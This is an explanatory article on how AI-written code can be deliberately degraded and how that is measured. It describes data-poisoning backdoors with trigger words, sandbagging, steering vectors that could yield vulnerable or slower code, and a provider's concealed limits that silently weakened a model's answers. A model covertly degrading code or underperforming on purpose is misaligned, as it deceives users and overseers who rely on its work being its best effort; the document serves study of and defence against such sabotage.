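# Deliberately inefficient and subtly sabotaged code from AI models, and how it is measured

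## Code that passes its tests and is still degraded

The usual check on a program written by a large language model is a test suite, which is a set of inputs paired with the outputs a correct program should give. Passing shows that the program gave the right answers on those inputs. It may still run far more slowly than it needs to, waste memory, fail on an untested input, or contain a security hole. Automated systems often check nothing beyond the tests. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (Chen et al., 2025) describes code-generation frameworks that accept a solution as soon as it passes, without measuring its running time or memory use.

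*Degraded code* is worse than the model could have written, in speed, resource use, correctness or security, whatever the cause. *Code sabotage* is degraded code that a model produces on purpose and presents as honest work. Both matter to people who depend on model-written code, and sabotage is a particular concern if the model might be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developer or user did not intend. But finding that a program is slow or faulty does not establish whether the model degraded it on purpose.

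### One function, written two ways

Take a function that checks whether any item in a list occurs twice. The plain way is to compare every item with every later one:

```python
def has_duplicate(items):
    for i in range(len(items)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(items)):
            if items[i] == items[j]:
                return True
    return False
```

The other way is to keep a set of the items seen so far and look each new item up in it:

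```python
def has_duplicate(items):
    seen = set()
    for x in items:
        if x in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(x)
    return False
```

A Python set is a *hash table*. Python computes a number from each item, called its hash, and uses it to choose where in memory to store the item. It can then usually find an item by checking one place instead of searching the whole collection.

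Suppose the list has no duplicates, so that neither function can stop early. For a list of n items, the first function compares all n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 499,500 comparisons at n = 1,000. At 100 million steps a second (a round figure, and high for Python), that takes about 5 milliseconds. At n = 1,000,000, it makes about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons, which take about 83 minutes. The second function needs a million lookups and a million insertions for the longer list. Even if each of those takes ten times as long as a comparison, it finishes in a fifth of a second.

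A typical test suite for this function might try an empty list, `[1, 2, 3]`, `[4, 7, 4]`, and perhaps a list of a hundred items. Both versions would pass. On the hundred items, the slow version makes 4,950 comparisons, which take a twentieth of a millisecond, too little time for anyone to notice.

Test suites meant to measure speed have the same weakness. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a task that asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The benchmark supplies a baseline with three nested loops and a faster version that uses a set, but the longest list in its tests has six items. If no three of them sum to zero, the baseline checks 20 triples and the faster version runs its inner loop 14 times. With a thousand items, the counts would be about 166 million and half a million.

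Le and colleagues took 1,538 tasks from four such benchmarks and ran the baseline and the supposedly faster version 30 times each. Only 94 of the supposedly faster versions (6.11%) were faster by a statistically significant margin. Two of the researchers read 308 of the remaining cases by hand, and 99 contained no meaningful change. The other 209 did contain a better algorithm or data structure, but the tests did not stress the code enough to reveal it.

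### Where the time and memory go

*Time complexity* is how the number of steps a program takes grows with the size n of its input. A step count f(n) is O(g(n)) if some constants c and n₀ satisfy f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every n ≥ n₀. The pairwise function is O(n²) because n(n−1)/2 never exceeds n²/2. Doubling the list roughly quadruples its work. The set version is O(n), at least on ordinary data, so its work doubles when the list does.

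The fast and slow versions can look almost identical. Replacing `set()` with `[]` and `add` with `append` in the second function makes it quadratic again, though it keeps the same single loop and the same line `if x in seen`. According to the Python documentation's *Time complexity of operations on built-in types*, that line takes O(n) steps when `seen` is a list and O(1), a fixed number, when it is a set. Someone in a hurry could easily write this version or approve it in review.

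Big O notation discards constant factors, which can be large. Xuhao Chen (2025), in the lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, gives timings for a C program that multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices with three nested loops, in all six possible loop orders. Every order does the same arithmetic and gets the right result, but the fastest took 178 seconds and the slowest 3,057, about 17 times as long. A processor fetches memory in contiguous blocks and keeps recent ones in a small, fast store called the cache. The slowest order jumps around in memory, so its miss rate in the last level of cache was 15.4%, compared with 1.0% for the fastest. A reviewer who checks only the time complexity will miss this problem, because all six orders are O(n³).

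The set version is faster but uses more memory. In an example from mooc.fi's university course *Data Structures and Algorithms*, a Python dictionary, which is built on a hash table like a set, takes up 36,960 bytes at 683 entries, or about 54 bytes an entry, and roughly doubles in size whenever it outgrows its space. The pairwise function needs only two counters. On a device with very little memory, or for lists that never exceed fifty items, the "slow" version may well be the sensible one. Whether code is worse than it should be therefore depends on what the job required, and that information is often missing from the prompt.

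Running time also depends on which input of a given size the program receives. If the first two items match, the pairwise function stops after one comparison, even on a list of a million, so a large test can also miss the problem. According to the Python documentation, each set lookup takes O(n) steps when every key hashes to the same value, which makes the set version quadratic. Ordinary data rarely causes this. But small integers in Python hash to themselves, as mooc.fi's *Slow hashing* (2026) explains, so someone who knows how the table works can choose numbers that collide. A message to Python's developers, *Algoritmic Complexity Attack on Python*, warned that large numbers of collisions might slow a hash table by a factor of 100 to 10,000. A timing test on ordinary data measures something close to the average case and does not show how slow the worst case is.

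### Wrong answers, weak security and bad experiments

Code that is slow because of a poor algorithm or a wasteful implementation of a good one still gives the right answers, but other degraded code is occasionally wrong. Suppose the second function stored each item's hash instead of the item itself, which looks like a harmless way to save space. Standard Python gives −1 and −2 the same hash, so the function would report a duplicate in `[-1, -2]`. It would still pass a test suite that used only small positive numbers.

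A model can make code less secure without causing any test to fail. Suppose the list holds the password-reset codes that a website sends out, and the function confirms that no code repeats. Codes from a predictable random-number generator will pass that check as readily as codes from a cryptographic one, but an attacker who works out the sequence can predict the next code.

A flawed experiment or training run is probably the hardest form to catch by testing. For example, machine-learning researchers check for duplicates between training data and test data, because a model that has already seen the test questions will score too high. If the check treats "Paris" and "paris" as different, it misses some duplicates. The program still finishes and prints a score, but the score is wrong, and there is no expected output to compare it with because the score is what the researchers wanted to find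 out. Similarly, a training run with slightly bad settings ends normally and produces a somewhat worse model.

### Capability, propensity and intent

A claim that a model sabotages code may be about capability, propensity, or intent, and evidence for one does little to support the others. *Capability* is what the model can do when told to. A researcher can measure it by instructing the model to write slow code that will get past a reviewer and counting how often it succeeds. *Propensity* is how often the model does this without being told to. Measuring it takes ordinary tasks with no such instruction, and many of them if the rate is low. *Intent* is whether a particular fault in a particular program was deliberate.

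A model could be very capable of sabotage and never commit it. A low measured propensity does not show that a specific program is free of sabotage, because a rate describes the whole collection of programs. A model that looks incapable may be *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below its ability.

The intent behind deliberately inefficient code may also belong to someone other than the model. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of quality problems in model-written code, includes a case in which a model trained on poisoned data reproduces a deliberately inefficient hardware design whenever a set trigger appears. Whoever poisoned the data planned that inefficiency, and the model probably didn't intend anything.

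Slowness alone doesn't show that a model deliberately degraded its code, because correct programs from the same model can vary in speed. In a small experiment in *SkelDPO*, Yu and Lyu (2026) picked one problem at random from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, and had Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, write 300 correct programs for it. All 300 gave the same outputs on the same inputs. Most ran between 1.0 and 1.5 times as fast as the slowest program, and a few ran up to three times as fast.

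Good solutions were rare. If the fastest program was three times as fast as the slowest, then a program 1.5 times as fast as the slowest still took twice as long as the fastest. An investigator who flagged every program that took at least twice the model's best time would have flagged most of the 300. Those programs meet the definition of degraded code, since the same model wrote better ones for the same task, but nothing suggests that any of them was sabotage. Models generate text partly by chance, so some of their programs are slower than others.

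Yu and Lyu also describe an array-deduplication task in which the version with a built-in set took 3 milliseconds and the version with nested loops took 27. Both versions were correct, and they differ in the same way as the two functions above. Someone who saw only the nested loops could measure the slowness accurately but would have no grounds for calling it deliberate.

The prompt can also affect speed. For each of 100 APPS tasks, Yu and Lyu ranked ten correct programs by running time, extracted the structures common to the fast ones and to the slow ones, and added one or the other to the problem description. New programs were 1.18 times as fast as before with the fast structures and 0.92 times as fast with the slow ones, which seems to mean that the latter ran about 8% slower. These effects are modest, and the spread among the 300 programs comes from one problem and one small model, so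 neither result should be used as a general allowance for honest variation. There is little doubt about the general direction, since the benchmarks that *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviews mostly find model-written code slower than a good human solution, and *PerfArena* (2026) found that equally correct models differ in efficiency.

### The Underhanded C Contest

People wrote deliberately slow, innocent-looking code long before language models could. The Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver of Binghamton University founded in 2005, invited programmers to write malicious C code that would survive a rigorous inspection and look like an honest mistake even if someone found it. The 2006 theme was performance. According to *2nd Underhanded C Contest Begins* (2006), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, entrants were to imagine that they were developers for an operating system vendor and write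 portable code that would run inexplicably slowly on a competitor's system. The program only had to read some text and print how often each word occurred.

Many entries exploited differences in the order in which processors store the bytes of a number, so that a loop ran for a long time on one machine and not on another. The winner, Bobby Brogan, did something simpler. His program loads the text into one long string and steps through it with a loop that begins:

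```c
for (i=0; i <= strlen(inputFromStdIn); ++i,++tmpwordsize)
```

C strings do not store their length, so `strlen` has to scan the string until it reaches the zero byte at the end, and this loop calls it again for every character. A text of a million characters therefore takes about 10¹² steps instead of a few million. On GNU/Linux, gcc optimises the repeated call away, so the program runs in linear time there but in quadratic time on Windows. On the results page of the Underhanded C Contest (2006), the organisers called the trick a "very common coding mistake", which is a large part of why it won.

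This kind of fault is common. *Grand Theft Auto Online*, a commercial game from Rockstar Games, shipped with nearly the same one, and with the duplicate-finding fault as well. *How I cut GTA Online loading times by 70%* (2021), on the site nee.lv, traces most of the game's six-minute loading time to a 10-megabyte list of about 63,000 shop items. The code that read the list repeatedly called `strlen` on the remaining text. It then compared each item with every earlier one to check for duplicates, nearly two billion checks in all, although every item was unique.

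Fixing the text-reading fault alone cut the loading time to 2 minutes 50 seconds, and fixing both faults cut it to 1 minute 50 seconds. The author did not blame the developer for the text-reading fault, because he had not known either that the standard text-reading function calls `strlen`. Rockstar paid him $10,000 and released its own fix in March 2021, about seven years after the game came out.

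## How a model can be made to write worse code

Someone who wants a language model to write worse code can ask for it in the prompt, fine-tune the model, plant a backdoor through its training data, or steer its internal activations while it runs. Anyone who can send the model a message can try prompting, while steering requires control of the machine that runs the model. Each method leaves evidence in a different place, and an investigator may be able to look in only one or two of them.

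### Instruction

The easiest way to make a model write worse code is to ask it to. A user can do this, and so can the company that runs the product, which usually puts its own text (the system prompt) before the user's. A stranger can also do it by writing a file or web page that the model reads. None of them needs access to the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and the weights don't change. The instruction will be in the prompt log if anyone keeps one. A user who cannot see the system prompt will not find an instruction there, but can sometimes run the same tasks on the same model without that prompt and compare the results.

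Models do follow instructions to write worse code, at least for security faults. For *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) needed pairs of safe and vulnerable programs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They gave it each coding task with and without an added line such as "skip input validation", sampled ten answers per prompt, and sorted the answers with CodeQL, a scanner for known weaknesses. For two of the five weaknesses they studied, the prompts without the added line produced too little vulnerable code, and the added line helped make up the shortfall.

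Well-meant instructions can also make code worse. In another test, Yan and Yao gave the model a list of pitfalls to avoid. The share of programs with unsafe deserialization (rebuilding an object from untrusted data, which can let an attacker run code) fell from 64.7% to 11.8%, but the share of correct programs also fell, from 58.8% to 15.7%.

Bad code in the prompt seems to influence a model much less than a bad instruction does. In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed six models either the vulnerable or the patched version of 200 C and C++ functions and asked for a new function in the same style. Seeing the vulnerable version raised the rate of vulnerable answers by only 1.0 to 5.5%, depending on the model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A small effect is still hard to rule out, because on average there were about 48 cases per model where only the vulnerable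 version led to a vulnerable answer, and 31 where only the patched version did.

The closest result on speed comes from Yu and Lyu, whose hints about the structure of slow solutions made new programs about 8% slower. They did not ask for slow code, and a direct request would probably slow programs more.

### Fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. Anyone who has the weights can do it, including anyone who downloads an open model, and some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. Fine-tuning leaves behind a new set of weights, the examples, and the records of the training run. An investigator who has both the old and the new weights can give the two models the same tasks and compare the results, but a customer of the finished product usually has neither set of weights.

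The obvious way to use this route is to train on examples of the fault, but code security can get worse even when the training text contains no code. Wu and colleagues built two training sets of matched size, one of benign comments and one of toxic comments, from Civil Comments, a collection of public comments that people have rated for toxicity. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a larger model specialised for code, and evaluated 17 variants in all. They ran each variant five times on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, and counted the faults with two automatic checkers, Bandit and Pylint.

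Vulnerabilities rose by 16% after training on benign comments and by 34% after training on toxic ones, while correctness stayed the same or improved. These are relative figures, so a 16% rise would take a rate of 10% to 11.6%. The average increase was 27.3% for the general-purpose Llama model and 9.5% for the coding model, Qwen. The increases grew with longer training, reaching 30.9% for Llama and 24.2% for Qwen after eight passes through the data.

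The evidence supports the direction of this result better than its size. HumanEval exercises are mostly small, self-contained functions that give an attacker little to exploit. Pylint is also a general Python checker, and although Wu and colleagues switched off several warnings unrelated to security, some of the remaining warnings may not have flagged exploitable flaws. Still, the difference between benign and toxic training was statistically significant (p = 0.004), and nobody in the experiment was trying to get worse code. A company that tunes a coding assistant on its customer-service chats might weaken the assistant's code in the same way without knowing it.

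Training a model on good code can also make some weaknesses more common. Yan and Yao fine-tuned their Llama model on 5,000 programs that were both safe and correct, a thousand for each weakness. Unsafe deserialization became rarer, but cross-site scripting (a hole that lets an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser) rose from 54.9% of programs to 70.6%, and failures to check security certificates rose from 5.9% to 19.6%.

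### A backdoor planted through training data

A *backdoor* is a trained behaviour that a model shows only when a specific trigger is present. The attacker writes examples that pair the trigger with faulty code and gets them into the training data, for instance by publishing them in a code repository that a developer later collects. The other examples are clean, so the model learns to behave normally without the trigger. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) considers an attacker who can poison a fraction of the data but has no control over the model's design, training or deployment.

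The poisoned training examples are the clearest evidence of a backdoor, but the company using the model may never see them. Ordinary testing will miss the backdoor unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

#### The slower adder

The deliberately inefficient hardware design cited in *Bridging Generation and Training* comes from *RTL-Breaker*, by Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an earlier open model from Meta, to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and poisoned between 4% and 5% of the training examples. They used GPT-3.5 to reword the prompts and vary the code, so that the model would learn to connect the fault with the trigger rather than memorise one example.

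In the case that bears on speed, the trigger was the word "arithmetic". A prompt for a 4-bit adder produced a *carry-lookahead* adder, and a prompt for a 4-bit "arithmetic adder" produced a *ripple-carry* adder, which is usually slower. The difference lies in how the circuit handles carries. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two bits at position i, and let cᵢ be the carry that comes into that position. Then:

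- gᵢ = aᵢ AND bᵢ, which is 1 if the position creates a carry
- pᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ, which is 1 if the position passes an incoming carry on
- cᵢ₊₁ = gᵢ OR (pᵢ AND cᵢ)

A ripple-carry adder works out the carries one after another, as people do on paper, so each position waits for the one before it. If a carry needs two gate delays to get through a position, it takes 8 to cross four bits and 128 to cross 64. Designers of a lookahead adder substitute each carry's equation into the next. For example, c₂ = g₁ OR (p₁ AND g₀) OR (p₁ AND p₀ AND c₀), which depends only on the numbers to be added and the first carry. The circuit can therefore compute its carries in parallel, but it is larger than a ripple-carry adder. In wide adders, engineers group the positions so that the delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the width.

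This is close to direct proof that poisoned data can make a model produce a slower design, and a correct ripple-carry adder would pass a test that checks only function. But it is one example, and at four bits the difference in speed is small. Mankali and colleagues do not report the delay of either circuit or how often the trigger worked. The two prompts also differ in more than the trigger word, and a model can produce different designs by chance. A ripple-carry adder is also a reasonable choice when space matters more than speed.

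The paper's faster adder also appears to be wrong. It shifts the carries one place too far, so its equations give 1 + 1 = 4. A functional test would reject it, so the example is not quite a swap of one correct circuit for a slower correct one.

The other backdoors they describe make the design behave wrongly in rare cases. If the prompt names a signal "writefifo", the model writes a buffer that stores incoming data in order but silently drops one particular value. The trigger "robust" makes it write a circuit that shares out access to memory unfairly for one pattern of requests. On VerilogEval, a standard set of tests for model-written Verilog, the backdoored models passed 95% and 97% as often as the clean model, too small a drop to reveal the backdoor.

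Mankali and colleagues looked for triggers among words that are rare in Verilog training data, such as "robust" and "secure". Some triggers were in the comments of the training code, but removing all the comments was a poor defence because it cut the model's pass rate by a factor of 1.62. For users who cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, *Semantic Consensus Decoding* proposes a defence that changes how the model chooses its output during generation.

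#### The endless loop

*Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with a much cruder fault. The researchers poisoned models that repair faulty Java functions, so that a trigger in the code made them return a "repaired" function with an endless loop. The trigger was a certain function name, a harmless unused line such as `int VAR = 0;`, or a subtler change to the code.

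The attack worked between 89% and 99% of the time on four models with 125 to 350 million parameters when 1% of the training data was poisoned. With only 0.1% poisoned, it still worked 61% of the time on CodeBERT, one of the smallest, when the trigger was a function name. Repairs without the trigger matched the reference repairs about as closely as before. These models are tiny and old by 2026 standards, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

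Yang and colleagues trace part of the problem to how training penalizes a model's mistakes. The usual penalty for one token (a word or piece of a word) is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the expected token. The penalty is about 0.7 at p = 0.5 but about 6.9 at p = 0.001, and it has no upper limit. The model finds the expected output in a poisoned example very unlikely, so that example can change the model's weights a lot. The models learned the main patterns in the data first and became sensitive to the triggers later. Yang and colleagues proposed a different penalty that limits how much poisoned examples can change the weights.

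An endless loop is far easier to catch than a slow adder, since any test that runs the affected path will hang. But it shows that a small amount of data can make a model write code with faults in its running time as well as in its answers.

### Steering

At each layer of a language model, every token has an *activation*, a list of several thousand numbers that later layers use to work out what comes next. *Steering* changes those numbers while the model runs. In the common method, as Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, describe it, a researcher collects examples with some trait and matching examples without it, runs both sets through the model, and records the activations at one layer. The *steering vector* v is the difference between the two averages:

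v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

While the model writes, the researcher replaces each activation h at that layer with:

h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Typically, α = 1 brings out the trait, α = −1 suppresses it, and values in between have milder effects.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If the examples with the trait average (4, 1) and those without it average (1, 1), the difference is v = (3, 0). Adding αv to an activation of (2, 5) gives (5, 5) at α = 1 and (32, 5) at α = 10. Language models usually rescale activations before the next computation. If the rescaling brings each list to length 1, the second number shrinks from 0.93 without steering to 0.71 at α = 1 and 0.15 at α = 10. If that number held information about what the function was supposed to do, the information would now be much weaker. Later layers also receive activations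 unlike any that occurred in training.

A vector made from averages usually also captures other differences between the two sets of examples, and a large α amplifies those too.

Steering needs access to the activations, so only those who run the model can use it: its developer, a hosting company, or anyone with a copy of an open model. It changes the software that runs the model and adds a small file, but leaves the prompt and the stored weights the same. One vector for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B is 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. An outside customer sees only the output. Anderson and colleagues note that companies are building steering into widely used products.

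Someone who supplies the examples for a steering vector could interfere as well. Anderson and colleagues tested this for traits such as power-seeking, though not for code, by corrupting sets of contrasting examples. Steering mostly still worked until 10–20% of the examples were corrupted. Beyond that, corrupted examples chosen to represent a different trait could weaken the intended effect and add a second, unwanted one. A more robust way of averaging removed much of the harm in most cases.

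#### Languages and libraries

In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) steered three open models, CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested five pairs of alternatives: Python and C++, PyTorch and TensorFlow, NumPy and CuPy, Matplotlib and Seaborn, and C++'s standard template library and Boost. For each pair, they tried steering at every layer on half of the prompts, then measured the effect of the best layer on the other half.

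With neutral prompts and no steering, the models mostly chose common options, such as Python and NumPy. Steering changed these choices almost completely in CodeGemma. It also had a strong effect in Qwen, though it brought out common options better than rare ones. The effect in Llama was weaker and less consistent. Steering often worked even when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, so a clear instruction from the user does not reliably protect against it.

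As Rahman and colleagues raised the strength α from 1 to 4.5 on the Matplotlib–Seaborn task, CodeGemma used the target library more often, but above a moderate strength its output became repetitive or incomplete. They used another language model to identify the language or library in each answer, which gives little evidence of whether the code worked or how fast it ran.

#### Secure code

Yan and Yao steered toward safer code and also measured how much correctness the code lost. They first looked for where in the model safe and vulnerable programs produced different activations. A simple classifier using activations from a single layer could tell the two apart with 71–87% accuracy. But the *attention heads* (small units within a layer) whose activations best revealed the difference were mostly not the ones that caused it. To find the ones that did, they switched heads off one at a time and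 measured how the model's preference for the safe program changed.

Steering those heads with one safety vector often made the code less correct. The researchers then built a second vector from safe programs, some that worked and some that did not, and applied it to the heads that mattered most for correctness. The table gives the share of programs that CodeQL flagged as vulnerable and then the share that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged correct.

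| Weakness | No steering | Safety vector | Safety and correctness vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (access to files outside the intended folder) | 32.9% / 72.9% | 27.1% / 54.3% | 30.0% / 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% / 90.2% | 17.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% / 25.5% | 33.3% / 9.8% | 37.2% / 27.5% |
| Missing certificate checks | 5.9% / 41.2% | 7.8% / 60.8% | 7.8% / 60.8% |
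| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7% / 58.8% | 19.6% / 54.9% | 0.0% / 94.1% |

With both vectors, the vulnerability rate fell by an average of about 26 percentage points and correctness rose by 7.5. Results varied widely by weakness. The rate of path traversal barely changed, and missing certificate checks became slightly more common. Each row is based on only 51 to 70 questions, and Yan and Yao chose the settings in the table using those same questions, so the figures probably overstate the improvement. When they chose the settings on separate examples, the combined score for safety and correctness still beat the unsteered model on four of the five weaknesses. The method also helped a second model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct.

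Yan and Yao warn that someone could reverse the sign of the safety vector to get more vulnerable code. This follows from the arithmetic, but they did not report testing it, and the reversed vector might not have an equally strong effect.

#### A vector from one harmful example

Steering a model toward bad code can also change its answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it more likely to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, got a similar result with a steering vector made from a single example.

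He asked Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct for a web server in Python and supplied the beginning of the code. He then adjusted a vector step by step to make one harmful continuation more likely, instead of averaging many examples. He made four vectors this way, one each for code that deleted every file, sent out the file of user accounts, ran any command a visitor sent, or gave an attacker remote control. The steered model often refused to answer, so he added another vector to suppress refusals.

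He then asked the steered model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. With the vector for sending out the account file, 27 of 100 answers to that question contained "surveil", compared with none without steering. The vector that only suppressed refusals had much less effect on how harmful the answers were.

At low strength, most answers stayed harmless. At moderate strength, more answers were harmful and fewer were coherent. At high strength, the model started writing code and talking about hacking, whatever the question.

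Odd answers to unrelated questions could be a sign that a model has been steered, but their absence would be weaker evidence that it hasn't. Dunefsky used blatantly malicious snippets and did not seem to see the effect with less obviously bad code. A nested loop is much less obvious than a command to delete every file, so steering a model toward inefficient code might not produce odd answers.

### The evidence for slower code

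The best evidence that a model can be made to write slower code comes from prompting and backdoors. Yu and Lyu measured running time and found that their prompts had a small effect. Mankali and colleagues got a different circuit design, of a kind that is usually slower, but did not time it. Yang and colleagues got loops that never finish. The fine-tuning experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Yan and Yao measured security and correctness, not running time. The steering experiments changed languages, libraries, security and general behaviour.

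Some of the choices that Rahman and colleagues steered affect speed. C++ is usually much faster than Python for heavy computation, and CuPy can run large array calculations on a graphics processor, while NumPy runs them on the CPU. A vector that moved a model from C++ to Python, or from CuPy to NumPy, could make a program much slower. But a reviewer would notice either change at a glance, unlike a list used in place of a set.

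A direct test of steering toward slow algorithms would be fairly easy to set up. A ranking like Yu and Lyu's would supply the two sets of examples for v, slow correct programs and fast correct ones. The researcher would steer the model toward the slow set, keep the programs that pass their tests, and time them on large inputs. The difficult part may be keeping the code correct, since a model that writes slow and broken programs is easy to catch. An attacker might try to use Yan and Yao's second vector for this.

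## The concealed limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it was using methods like these on a commercial product. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards against misuse. One of them made the model less useful for certain AI development work without notifying the user. Anthropic stopped concealing this within about 48 hours.

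### What Anthropic announced

Most of the safeguards were visible. *Classifiers*, separate AI systems that check requests, flagged those about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or *distillation* (training another model on Claude's output). An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests instead, and the user saw a notice. According to the launch post, quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (Lambert, 2026), more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback.

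Anthropic disclosed the concealed safeguard only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's testing and safety, and did not mention it in the launch post. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the passage in full. The safeguard applied to requests aimed at developing frontier (the most capable) language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), the infrastructure that spreads training across many machines, and the design of machine-learning chips. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but Anthropic would "limit effectiveness" through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

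Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations might have noticed it more than the low average suggests. If they sent an average amount of traffic, it would have affected roughly 30% of their requests or more, and if they sent ten times the average, about 3%.

### What each method would do to a coding answer

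Anthropic did not publish the details, but the general methods are well known. Suppose an engineer asks for code that removes duplicates from ten billion web pages before a training run. A good answer would split the work across many machines so that none has to keep track of every page.

Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. The system might delete the words "ten billion", or add a line asking for a short and simple solution. The model might then use one Python set, as in the faster duplicate-finder at the start, which is sensible for a small collection. For ten billion pages, the table alone would take about 540 gigabytes, assuming 54 bytes per entry as in the earlier dictionary example. The added line could also be an instruction to underperform, which the model would then be following.

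Steering would shift the model's activations as it wrote, without changing the engineer's prompt. A vector might move the model away from its knowledge of large training runs. The experiments on security and library choice suggest that the side effects would be hard to control, so the engineer might get a reasonable design with more mistakes, or a vaguer design.

*Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In a common version, low-rank adaptation, the trainer takes a table of weights W with d rows and d columns and learns two thin tables, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and d columns. The model then uses

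W + BA

in place of W. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. A company could train them on mediocre answers about AI development and load them only when a classifier flags a request. The engineer would get fluent code with a mediocre design, and other users would get the original model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026, revised 11 June) reports that early prototypes of the methods caused "repeated reasoning failures" and apparent distress in the model. Anthropic was tracking distress out of concern for the model's welfare. The version it launched did not increase the signs of distress, but that is little evidence about the quality of the code.

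### The missing measurement

Anthropic estimated how often the safeguard would act, but no one seems to have published a measurement of how much worse it made the code. Outsiders had very little time to measure this. Anthropic announced the change to a visible safeguard on 10 June. *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research* records that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers on 12 June, after the US government ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals.

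The effect of the visible safeguards is easier to see. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard stopped the model and Opus 4.8 finished the task.

Anthropic also had a test close to the restricted work, in which a model tries to speed up code that trains a small language model. The code must still pass every correctness check. Over roughly 30 attempts each, the average speedup was 69.6 times for Mythos 5 and 32.6 times for Opus 4.8. The results don't include a figure for Fable 5 with the concealed limits switched on, which would have been the most useful one here.

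Opus 4.8 scored lower, although its best attempts came close to the best of its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which averaged 50.7 times. It usually stopped after one round of further improvements and judged the result good enough. Someone who received that code would have a competent program that ran slower than it could have, and a concealed limit might produce the same result.

### The objections and the reversal

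Many researchers were angry within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, who called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for anyone else doing that research. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) that he did not want a model that silently corrupted its answers to slow down other people's research.

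A more practical objection concerned *false positives*, harmless requests that a classifier wrongly flags. Earlier Claude safeguards were visible, so users could complain about them, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* credits those complaints with making the classifiers more accurate. Because the new safeguard was hidden, users could not report its mistakes, and Anthropic could have widened it later without outsiders noticing. AI safety researchers often work on training language models too, and several could not tell whether the limit covered their own projects.

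Anthropic had separate reasons for the limit and for hiding it. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it expected the developers it worried about most to ignore the ban.

Anthropic explained the concealment in a statement that *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

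Probing is a serious concern because people who want to get around a classifier can send many versions of a request and keep the changes that stop it from firing. With a visible notice, they know after each attempt whether it worked. Without one, they have to judge whether the answer is slightly worse than it should be, which is slow and unreliable. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reasonably asks why, if silence protects so well, Anthropic did not use it for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more urgent.

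In the same statement, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests about frontier development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other categories. API users would get a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback. Anthropic warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests until it improved the classifiers.

One reader commented under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* that Fable 5 had already switched him to Opus 4.8 while he was checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. He said the work was good and that he would not have known about the switch without the notice.

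### Whether a disclosed limit is sabotage

The dispute is partly about what disclosure has to cover. Anthropic told the public that it would weaken some answers, but it did not tell users which ones. Someone who read the system card carefully could decide not to rely on Fable 5 for training infrastructure, but could not tell whether a particular program had been weakened. Other users would take a weakened answer for the model's best effort.

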